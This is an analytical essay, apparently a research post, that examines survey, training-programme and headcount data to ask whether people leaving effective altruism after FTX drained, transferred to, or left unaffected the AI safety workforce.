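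The figure from the EA Survey is the least reliable. About 1,500 people took the survey in 2014, and in 2018 only 885 respondents said they had joined by 2014. The estimate counts everyone missing as having left, though many probably just didn't take the survey again. The same method would imply, implausibly, that about three quarters of the traceable 2022 respondents had left by 2024, because Rethink Priorities could not find them among that year's respondents. The comparison between 2022 and 2024 is more useful for testing a guess that the scandals had driven out the left wing in particular. Of those who described themselves as left-wing in 2022, 77% were missing in 2024, compared with 73% of the centre-left and 74% of the centre.

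Todd estimated that about 10% of the most committed and socially connected members would drop out or become less involved over five years, and perhaps 20% of the roughly 2,000 most engaged people as a whole. The second estimate amounts to 400 people, or about 80 a year, in a period without a major scandal. Todd noted that EA had not yet been through such a scandal and that departures might cluster around one, so the estimates might be too low for the years that followed. But at that rate, about 80 highly engaged people would have left or cut back in 2023 even if FTX had stayed solvent, and a dozen exit accounts are not enough to show that more than 80 did.

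Before the scandals, people also seem to have left for less dramatic reasons. West, who worked at CEA, interviewed about 20 people who knew something about why members left. Most of the interviewees organised groups outside universities. Without prompting, 11 said that people could not find a way to contribute. Nine mentioned a poor cultural fit, conflict with other members or disagreement about causes, but only one of the nine was referring to causes. Seven mentioned people who never came back after a big life event, such as a move or a baby, and five mentioned burnout or mental health.

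These reports are second-hand, and organisers may never hear the real reason someone left. Still, the most common answer, that people could not find a useful role, is almost absent from the exit accounts, as we would expect from Hirschman's argument. The published accounts are probably a poor guide to why most people left, though a fair one to what angry or disappointed people thought.

One of West's interviewees thought that conflict with another person nearly always played a part when a heavily engaged member left. If so, some people who wrote essays about leadership or longtermism may have left out a quarrel. West's best guess, with wide margins of error, was that EA kept its members slightly better than large American religious programmes for high-school students, and perhaps slightly worse than vegetarianism.

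### Do people know whether they will leave?

Sleegers and Moss found that 84.1% of respondents to the 2022 EA Survey thought they were likely to be involved in EA in three years' time, 10.9% put the chances at about even and 5.1% thought it unlikely. People who gave longtermist causes, including AI, higher priority relative to causes such as global poverty were more likely to expect to stay. The correlation was modest (0.29), but it suggests that the people most at risk of leaving were not mainly those who cared about AI.

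The 2024 EA Survey, which 2,078 people took, included the question again. The answers had hardly changed, with 85.9% expecting to stay and 4.7% expecting to leave. People who gave AI high priority were no longer much more likely to expect to stay than people who gave it low priority. Average satisfaction was 7.11 out of 10, against 7.16 in 2022. The survey again mostly missed people who had left in the meantime, so its results are less reassuring than they look.

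People are not very good at predicting whether they will stay in effective altruism. LotteG was "all in" a few months before cutting nearly all ties. *On being an EA for decades* (Hutchinson, 2024) describes a 2012 email thread in which about ten early members pretended to have left and explained why. Michelle Hutchinson's imagined reasons included a better-paid job, children, a partner's move, and new trustees whose judgement she trusted less. At the time she thought it quite likely that she would leave within ten years. In 2024, after the worst of the scandals, she was still working for 80,000 Hours, and almost everyone on the thread was still devoting their time to helping others. The group is hardly typical, since it included William MacAskill and Toby Ord.

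No survey since 2024 appears to have asked people about leaving or why they left. One reader commenting on Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary of the 2024 results, asked why there had been no survey in 2025. The more recent figures mostly count participation. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again*, engagement with its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025, more than double its target. That is good evidence of a recovery, but net growth doesn't show how many people left. An increase from 1,000 participants to 1,220 could mean that 50 left and 270 joined, or that 300 left and 520 joined.

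## Whether AI safety lost or gained people

People who left effective altruism (EA) after 2022 may have stopped working on AI safety, kept working on it without calling themselves effective altruists, or never worked on it. Attendance figures for EA programmes can't show which of these was common, and neither can a survey that mostly reaches people who stayed.

The departures were a *drain* on AI safety if people who left effective altruism also stopped working on safety. In that case, former effective altruists would be working in unrelated jobs, and safety organisations would have lost experienced staff in 2023 and 2024. People who entered the field through EA would also have left it more often than colleagues who came from elsewhere, such as a computer science department.

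If the departures were a *transfer*, people stopped calling themselves effective altruists but continued working on AI safety, or even took it up, so the field kept its workers.

The departures may also have had no visible effect on AI safety, because most of the people who left had worked on poverty, animals or running EA itself. In that case, EA would have shrunk for a while, but the safety field would have stayed much the same in size and make-up.

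Each hypothesis surely describes some people, so the question is how many. Distinguishing a transfer from no visible effect requires information about individuals, because the total headcount is the same in both cases.

### What the named writers did next

People who wrote about leaving under their own names are the easiest to track. The table uses only what they have said publicly about their own work.

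| Writer | AI safety work before leaving | AI safety work afterwards | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Carey | None described in his essay | None described in his essay | Unclear |
| Elizabeth Van Nostrand | None described in her account | None described; worked on a plan to rescue EA | Unclear |
| Émile Torres | Studied existential risk as a longtermist | Campaigns against longtermism and EA | Disputed |
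| Keerthana Gopalakrishnan | None described; volunteered at EA conferences | None described; thinks AI very unlikely to wipe out humanity | No visible effect |
| Yarrow Bouchard | None described; ran a student group focused on poverty | None described; argues against forecasts of imminent AGI | No visible effect |
| Holly Elmore | Took up campaigning for a pause while still in EA | Runs PauseAI US | Transfer |

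Nobody in the table describes quitting an AI safety job because of the scandals. Torres is the closest case of someone AI safety lost, but dates the break to around 2019, and readers will disagree about whether a critic of longtermism is working against AI safety or on a different version of it. Outside the table, the closest thing to testimony that people left the field is Gopalakrishnan's second-hand remark that other women had already done so.

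Six writers are too few to estimate how often people left AI safety. Even if all six had been safety researchers chosen at random and none had left the field, that would be weak evidence against a large loss of researchers. If the true chance of leaving were one in three, all six would still stay about 9% of the time ((2/3)^6). The actual sample is much weaker because the six chose to write rather than being selected at random. Most of them also never described doing AI safety work, so they had none to abandon.

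### How many people work on AI safety

Counts of the whole field avoid that problem but have others. In 2026, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* put the number of people working full time to reduce the risks of advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. That March, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. This much smaller figure was a rough estimate based on how the AI companies staffed their safety work, so it would miss most people at charities, universities and government institutes.

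A more detailed count from September 2025 gave a total of about 1,100 full-time workers, some 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. It covered 115 organisations, found through web searches and an AI research tool. The staff numbers were guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. People who knew the organisations soon found mistakes. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had 18 technical staff, not 10. Someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. One organisation appeared twice. Others pointed out that the list missed Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without calling it that. The total is probably too low, by an unknown amount.

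The same approach had given about 400 people in 2022, with 300 technical workers and 100 others. In the comments on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), one reader noted that EA's official introduction and 80,000 Hours both put the field at around 300. Both relied on a website called AI Watch, so their agreement was only weak evidence for that figure.

By these counts, the field grew from 400 people to 1,100 in three years, although some of the increase came from the later count listing more organisations. Almost two fifths of the technical workers in the 2025 count were at organisations founded in 2023 or later. The largest of these was Britain's AI Security Institute, with 50. A government institute can hire people who have never heard of EA as well as people who have just left it.

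The 2025 count included a graph of the field's size in every year since 2010, in which the line keeps rising through the FTX scandal. But the graph could not have shown a drain, because it assumes that each organisation always had as many staff as it had in 2025. An organisation founded in 2015 that lost half its researchers in 2023 and replaced them in 2024 would appear as a flat line. Only the totals for 2022 and 2025, each counted at the time, are evidence of how the field changed between those years.

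### Applicants and alumni

Training programmes keep better records. The best documented is MATS, a 12-week fellowship that places newcomers with established AI safety researchers. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, reported in *AI safety undervalues founders* that applications for fellowships were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers in the field was growing 1.25-fold. At those rates, applications would grow nearly sixfold in three years, while the number of researchers would about double.

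MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022, just before FTX collapsed, and 4.3% in the summer of 2025. About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026 and about 120 received offers, according to an unsigned analysis of selection data from MATS (2026). The scandals did not leave this programme short of applicants, and it could easily have filled its places even if FTX had put off 50 potential applicants.

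Replacing someone who leaves doesn't always make up for the loss, however. 80,000 Hours points out that a safety job can attract hundreds of applicants and the best candidate can still be much better than the next. Experienced researchers who can supervise others are particularly scarce. Carey described the disillusioned people he knew as older, more independent-minded and more academically successful than average. If he was right, and if some of them worked on AI, losing 20 people could have done real damage even while thousands of students were applying for fellowships.

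Alumni surveys come closest to testing the drain hypothesis directly, because they follow people who were in the field when the scandals broke. Richards summarised a survey that MATS ran in 2024, well after the worst of the scandals, of alumni from its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working, in a job or independently, on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Only one person (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable.

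The survey got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in all. At least 56 of them were still in the field. That would be 36% of all alumni if every nonrespondent had left, and the share would rise to 90% if every nonrespondent had stayed. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to be working on alignment, it would be about 57%. A considerable number of alumni could therefore have left, though the survey found no evidence of this. It also didn't separate alumni who had been effective altruists from those who hadn't.

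MATS now advertises that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety or security. An unsigned analysis treats a later alumni survey, with 123 respondents, as an upper bound on the programme's impact, because successful and engaged alumni were the most likely to answer. Some alumni are also hard to classify, because they would count as lost to AI safety in a tally of jobs but not in a survey of interests. One told MATS that they had a postdoctoral job on other topics but still thought about alignment in their spare time.

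### Different people, or the same people?

Even if AI safety replaced everyone it lost, the new people could differ from those who left. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, one critic wrote that half the participants in recent MATS programmes could not really explain, by the end, why AI might be an existential risk. A participant in the fourth and eighth programmes thought this was "somewhat true", but said most participants were very worried about the risk. A significant minority had apparently pre-ordered a new book on the subject by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of AI catastrophe.

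Kidd replied that participants' technical ability had risen steadily, citing mentors' ratings, the jobs participants got and their coding test scores. The later analysis gives neither side much support. Mentors' ratings hardly changed between the sixth and ninth programmes, and the coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors rated them.

Another commenter explained the change by saying that the first programmes drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years and had been waiting for something like MATS. Once those people had taken part, each larger cohort had to include more newcomers. That would have happened without any scandal, so finding fewer committed effective altruists in a 2025 cohort is not by itself evidence that they had left.

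### How people entered the field

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, asked people in 2020 and 2023 what had led them to their work. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of its grantmaking staff, gives the 2023 results. The 329 respondents worked on catastrophic risks or were likely to, and each listed the four biggest influences on their career without being given options. A quarter named a university group, 20% 80,000 Hours and 12% EA conferences. Yudkowsky's writing came next, at 11%.

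These figures suggest that EA was a very important way into the field before FTX collapsed. They probably exaggerate its importance, since Coefficient Giving found some of the respondents through organisations it funds, and the respondents knew who was asking. The university groups counted in the figures also included some devoted to AI safety alone. The answers mostly reflect events between 2020 and 2022, before the scandals, so they don't show the scandals' effects.

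According to the essay, which gives no figure, many more people who did important AI safety work came to it through EA before 2023, and now it is more common for them to encounter AI safety directly. The essay includes several of these people's stories, but the writer chose them, so they are only illustrations. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants for AI governance, read a book by William MacAskill, joined Oxford's EA group and became interested in AI by arguing with friends there. Adam Kaufman, now at the research group Redwood Research, joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety club, made most of his close friends there and met a future employer at one of the club's retreats. He could have entered the field in much the same way if EA had dissolved in 2022.

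A shift towards direct entry fits the transfer hypothesis, but it concerns newcomers. Someone who joined an AI safety club in 2024 and was never involved in EA did not transfer from it. To measure transfer, researchers would have to ask established safety workers whether they used to call themselves effective altruists and whether they still do.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports on surveys of about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers. The surveys can't show how far the two groups overlap, because the EA survey was for people who did not do technical alignment work. AE Studio also recruited nearly everyone through the EA Forum and LessWrong, so it probably missed researchers who had cut ties with those communities.

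Its results suggest that the two groups differed in character. About 80% of the effective altruists called themselves politically progressive, against 55% of the researchers, and the effective altruists valued compassion more on a questionnaire about moral attitudes. About 60% of the researchers had been involved for less than two years. A field with so many recent arrivals would soon look less like EA even if every effective altruist in it had stayed and still identified as one.

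### How large could the loss be?

We have no direct measurement of the loss, but a calculation with invented numbers can show what size is plausible. Suppose that 400 AI safety workers belonged to the EA community in late 2022, and that the scandals led 10% of them to leave it who would otherwise have stayed. If a quarter of those 40 people also left the field, AI safety would have lost 10 people.

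| Assumption | Extra share who leave EA | Share of those who also leave the field | Workers lost out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| Middling | 10% | 25% | 10 |
| Severe | 30% | 50% | 60 |

Even the severe case would be hard to see in a field that added about 700 people in three years, but it could still have been very noticeable to the people who ran small organisations. If two researchers left an organisation that had eight, it would lose a quarter of them.

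The calculation omits people who would have joined AI safety but never did. Suppose that EA had been bringing 100 new workers a year into the field and that the scandals deterred a fifth of them in each of two years. That makes 40 missing recruits. If half of them entered by another route, the field lost 20, which is twice the middle estimate for people who left. The calculation also omits people who joined because the field had become less closely tied to EA. If there were 15 of those, the net loss would be 10 + 20 − 15, or 15 people. If there were 40, the field would have gained 10.

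The number of missing recruits is therefore at least as important as the number who left, but there is only a little evidence about it. In the comments on *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX*, David Moss cited Rethink Priorities polling suggesting that FTX had done EA fairly little harm among the general public and students at elite American universities. Carey was still worried because, although only about 5% of the people in one set of interviews had mentioned FTX, those who knew about it had a much lower opinion of EA. He expected more people to hear about it through Bankman-Fried's trial, a book and several planned films. But if only one potential recruit in 20 had FTX in mind, a fifth is probably too high a guess for the share who stayed away, at least in the first year.

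New recruits do not always help AI safety either. One commenter on Kidd's post had spent much of 2018 to 2020 at workshops meant to bring people into the field. The workshops' clearest effect, the commenter wrote, was that a participant with little interest in AI safety quit an unrelated job a few months later to work on making OpenAI's systems more capable. Elmore has argued that this outcome is typical, calling EA's AI safety work "a talent program for Anthropic". The MATS survey found only one respondent working on capabilities, which counts against the strongest version of this complaint. But MATS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the main employers of its alumni, so Elmore would still object to many of the jobs that MATS counts as successes.

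### Why growth does not disprove a drain

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same month that FTX collapsed. Millions of people who had never thought about AI began using it, and some of them started to worry. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes the following year. AI companies were also expanding quickly, with OpenAI growing from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by 2025. A company growing that fast can hire more safety researchers even if it gives them a smaller share of its budget.

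These events would have enlarged the field whether or not effective altruists were leaving it. The effect of the scandals is the difference between the field's size in 2025 and the size it would have reached had FTX never collapsed, which nobody can count. If it would have had 1,200 people instead of 1,100, the scandals left the field 100 people smaller, even though it was growing faster than ever before.

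The loss of FTX's money pushed down the number of people working on AI safety. Carey guessed that between 200 and 800 effective altruists had lost a lot through FTX, such as a job, their savings or their dignity. Researchers who left the field because a grant fell through would look like part of an exodus, but they would have left even if Bankman-Fried had gone bankrupt without committing fraud.

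80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth to language models, but doubts that it would have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruitment and training. Its main evidence is the Coefficient Giving survey, in which about 60% of respondents named a recruitment or training project among their main influences. Some of those respondents came through these projects, so the argument is partly circular. 80,000 Hours also reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, a small training organisation, now have full-time AI safety jobs. The field had about 1,100 workers in 2025, so this would mean nearly all of them had taken a BlueDot course. BlueDot probably uses a broader definition of an AI safety job than the one behind that total.

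To separate the effect of the scandals from other causes, a researcher could list everyone who worked on AI safety in October 2022, use old biographies and conference programmes to sort them by whether they had a background in EA, and see who was still in the field three years later. Both groups experienced the release of ChatGPT and the hiring boom. If, for example, 85% of the people without an EA background had stayed but only 75% of those with one, the difference would suggest a drain, although the researcher would have to exclude people who lost FTX grants. If both groups had stayed at the same rate and half of the EA group had stopped calling themselves effective altruists, that would be a transfer. Nobody seems to have published a study like this.

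### Did cause-specific communities overtake EA?

In early 2023, Carey forecast that within a few years most people doing EA work would want to promote their own causes directly. He expected EA to grow more slowly or shrink for a while, and thought communities built around single causes might eventually overtake it. People had told him that it made sense to recruit AI safety workers through EA because EA was unusually persuasive, the danger from AI sounded too strange to explain without preparation, and someone with the right motives would do more trustworthy work. Carey thought FTX had made EA less persuasive and a poorer guide to anyone's character. He also thought that books about existential risk and progress in AI had each made the danger much easier to explain.

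He was right about direct promotion. In 2025, Matt Reardon's *The soul of EA is in trouble* described a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identified only as people working on AI safety. Local EA groups were changing their names, and some university groups had become AI safety groups. Reardon gave no counts, and he admitted that his account of a retreat, where three or four of the 25 guests were vegetarian and almost every session concerned AI, was partly fictional. But he knew the community well, and he was describing people moving from EA to AI safety.

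Carey's prediction that EA would shrink held only until 2025, when engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) programmes recovered. CEA reports that attendance at its EA Global conferences rose from 2,294 in 2024 to 2,943 in 2025. *A reflection on EA Global London 2025* gives that event's attendance as 1,596, the largest of any EA Global so far. Some of EA's growth may have come from people who were mainly interested in AI, since more than 400 people attended the closing session in London, where MacAskill and a colleague discussed how EA relates to AI safety.

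Whether AI safety has overtaken EA depends on the measure. CEA estimates that about 2,700 people who recently took part in its programmes were doing significant work based on EA principles in 2025, more than twice that year's count of AI safety workers. Many people could be included in both figures. In training, AI safety may already be ahead. CEA counted roughly 1,700 people who graduated in 2025 from its online courses or from introductory programmes at groups it supports. Two organisations that support AI safety training estimated that about 2,000 people would complete research fellowships in 2026. A research fellowship usually takes far more time than an introductory course.

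*Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* proposed a clearer separation, with AI safety growing inside the AI research community and EA growing through other causes and as a movement of its own. New government institutes and university laboratories fit that plan, but the crowd in London doesn't.

### Would AI safety inherit EA's faults?

Carey also warned that a new AI safety community founded by effective altruists could have many of the same problems. It might form its own subculture, and people who believed AI could kill everyone would easily justify reckless or illegal acts. He thought some crimes, such as attacks on AI researchers, might become more likely. But he saw a new community as a chance to reset the culture.

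Moss was less hopeful about a reset. He thought a good culture would be harder to maintain across several separate fields, and that a community devoted to one cause might behave worse than EA, which at least openly tried to promote certain virtues. Another commenter credited EA with removing bad actors from animal advocacy, partly because funders insisted on proper employment practices. One evaluator of animal charities, for instance, now asks about their harassment policies. If he was right, people working on a cause can lose some protection from bad actors when they separate from EA.

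Carey answered that people with shared interests could still cooperate. He objected to the recruiting, the branding and the habit of reasoning from group identity. Someone else replied that these things appear whenever people organise into groups.

Some of the conditions that caused trouble in EA are present in AI safety, and a few are worse. Men outnumbered women by about two to one among the effective altruists in AE Studio's survey, but by almost nine to one among the alignment researchers. Moving to technical safety research would not help a woman who left EA because she was tired of being the only woman in the room. Personal connections also matter in AI safety. In MATS's selection data, a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted an applicant's success better than any other kind of reference. The referee may know the applicant's work well, but Carey thought that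 trust between insiders had also helped Bankman-Fried.

Funding is the hardest part of EA to leave. *You can just leave EA* argues that people can keep their friends, conversations and intellectual community without the label, but concedes that funding is "tough", because accepting it creates a bond. Researchers at companies and government institutes can avoid this problem, but those who depend on grants mostly can't, because Coefficient Giving funds both EA and AI safety. Its team for recruiting and training people gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and has 11 staff, a third of the organisation's grantmakers for AI. A researcher at a safety charity who gives up the EA name, conferences and friends may still need approval from one of those roughly 33 grantmakers.
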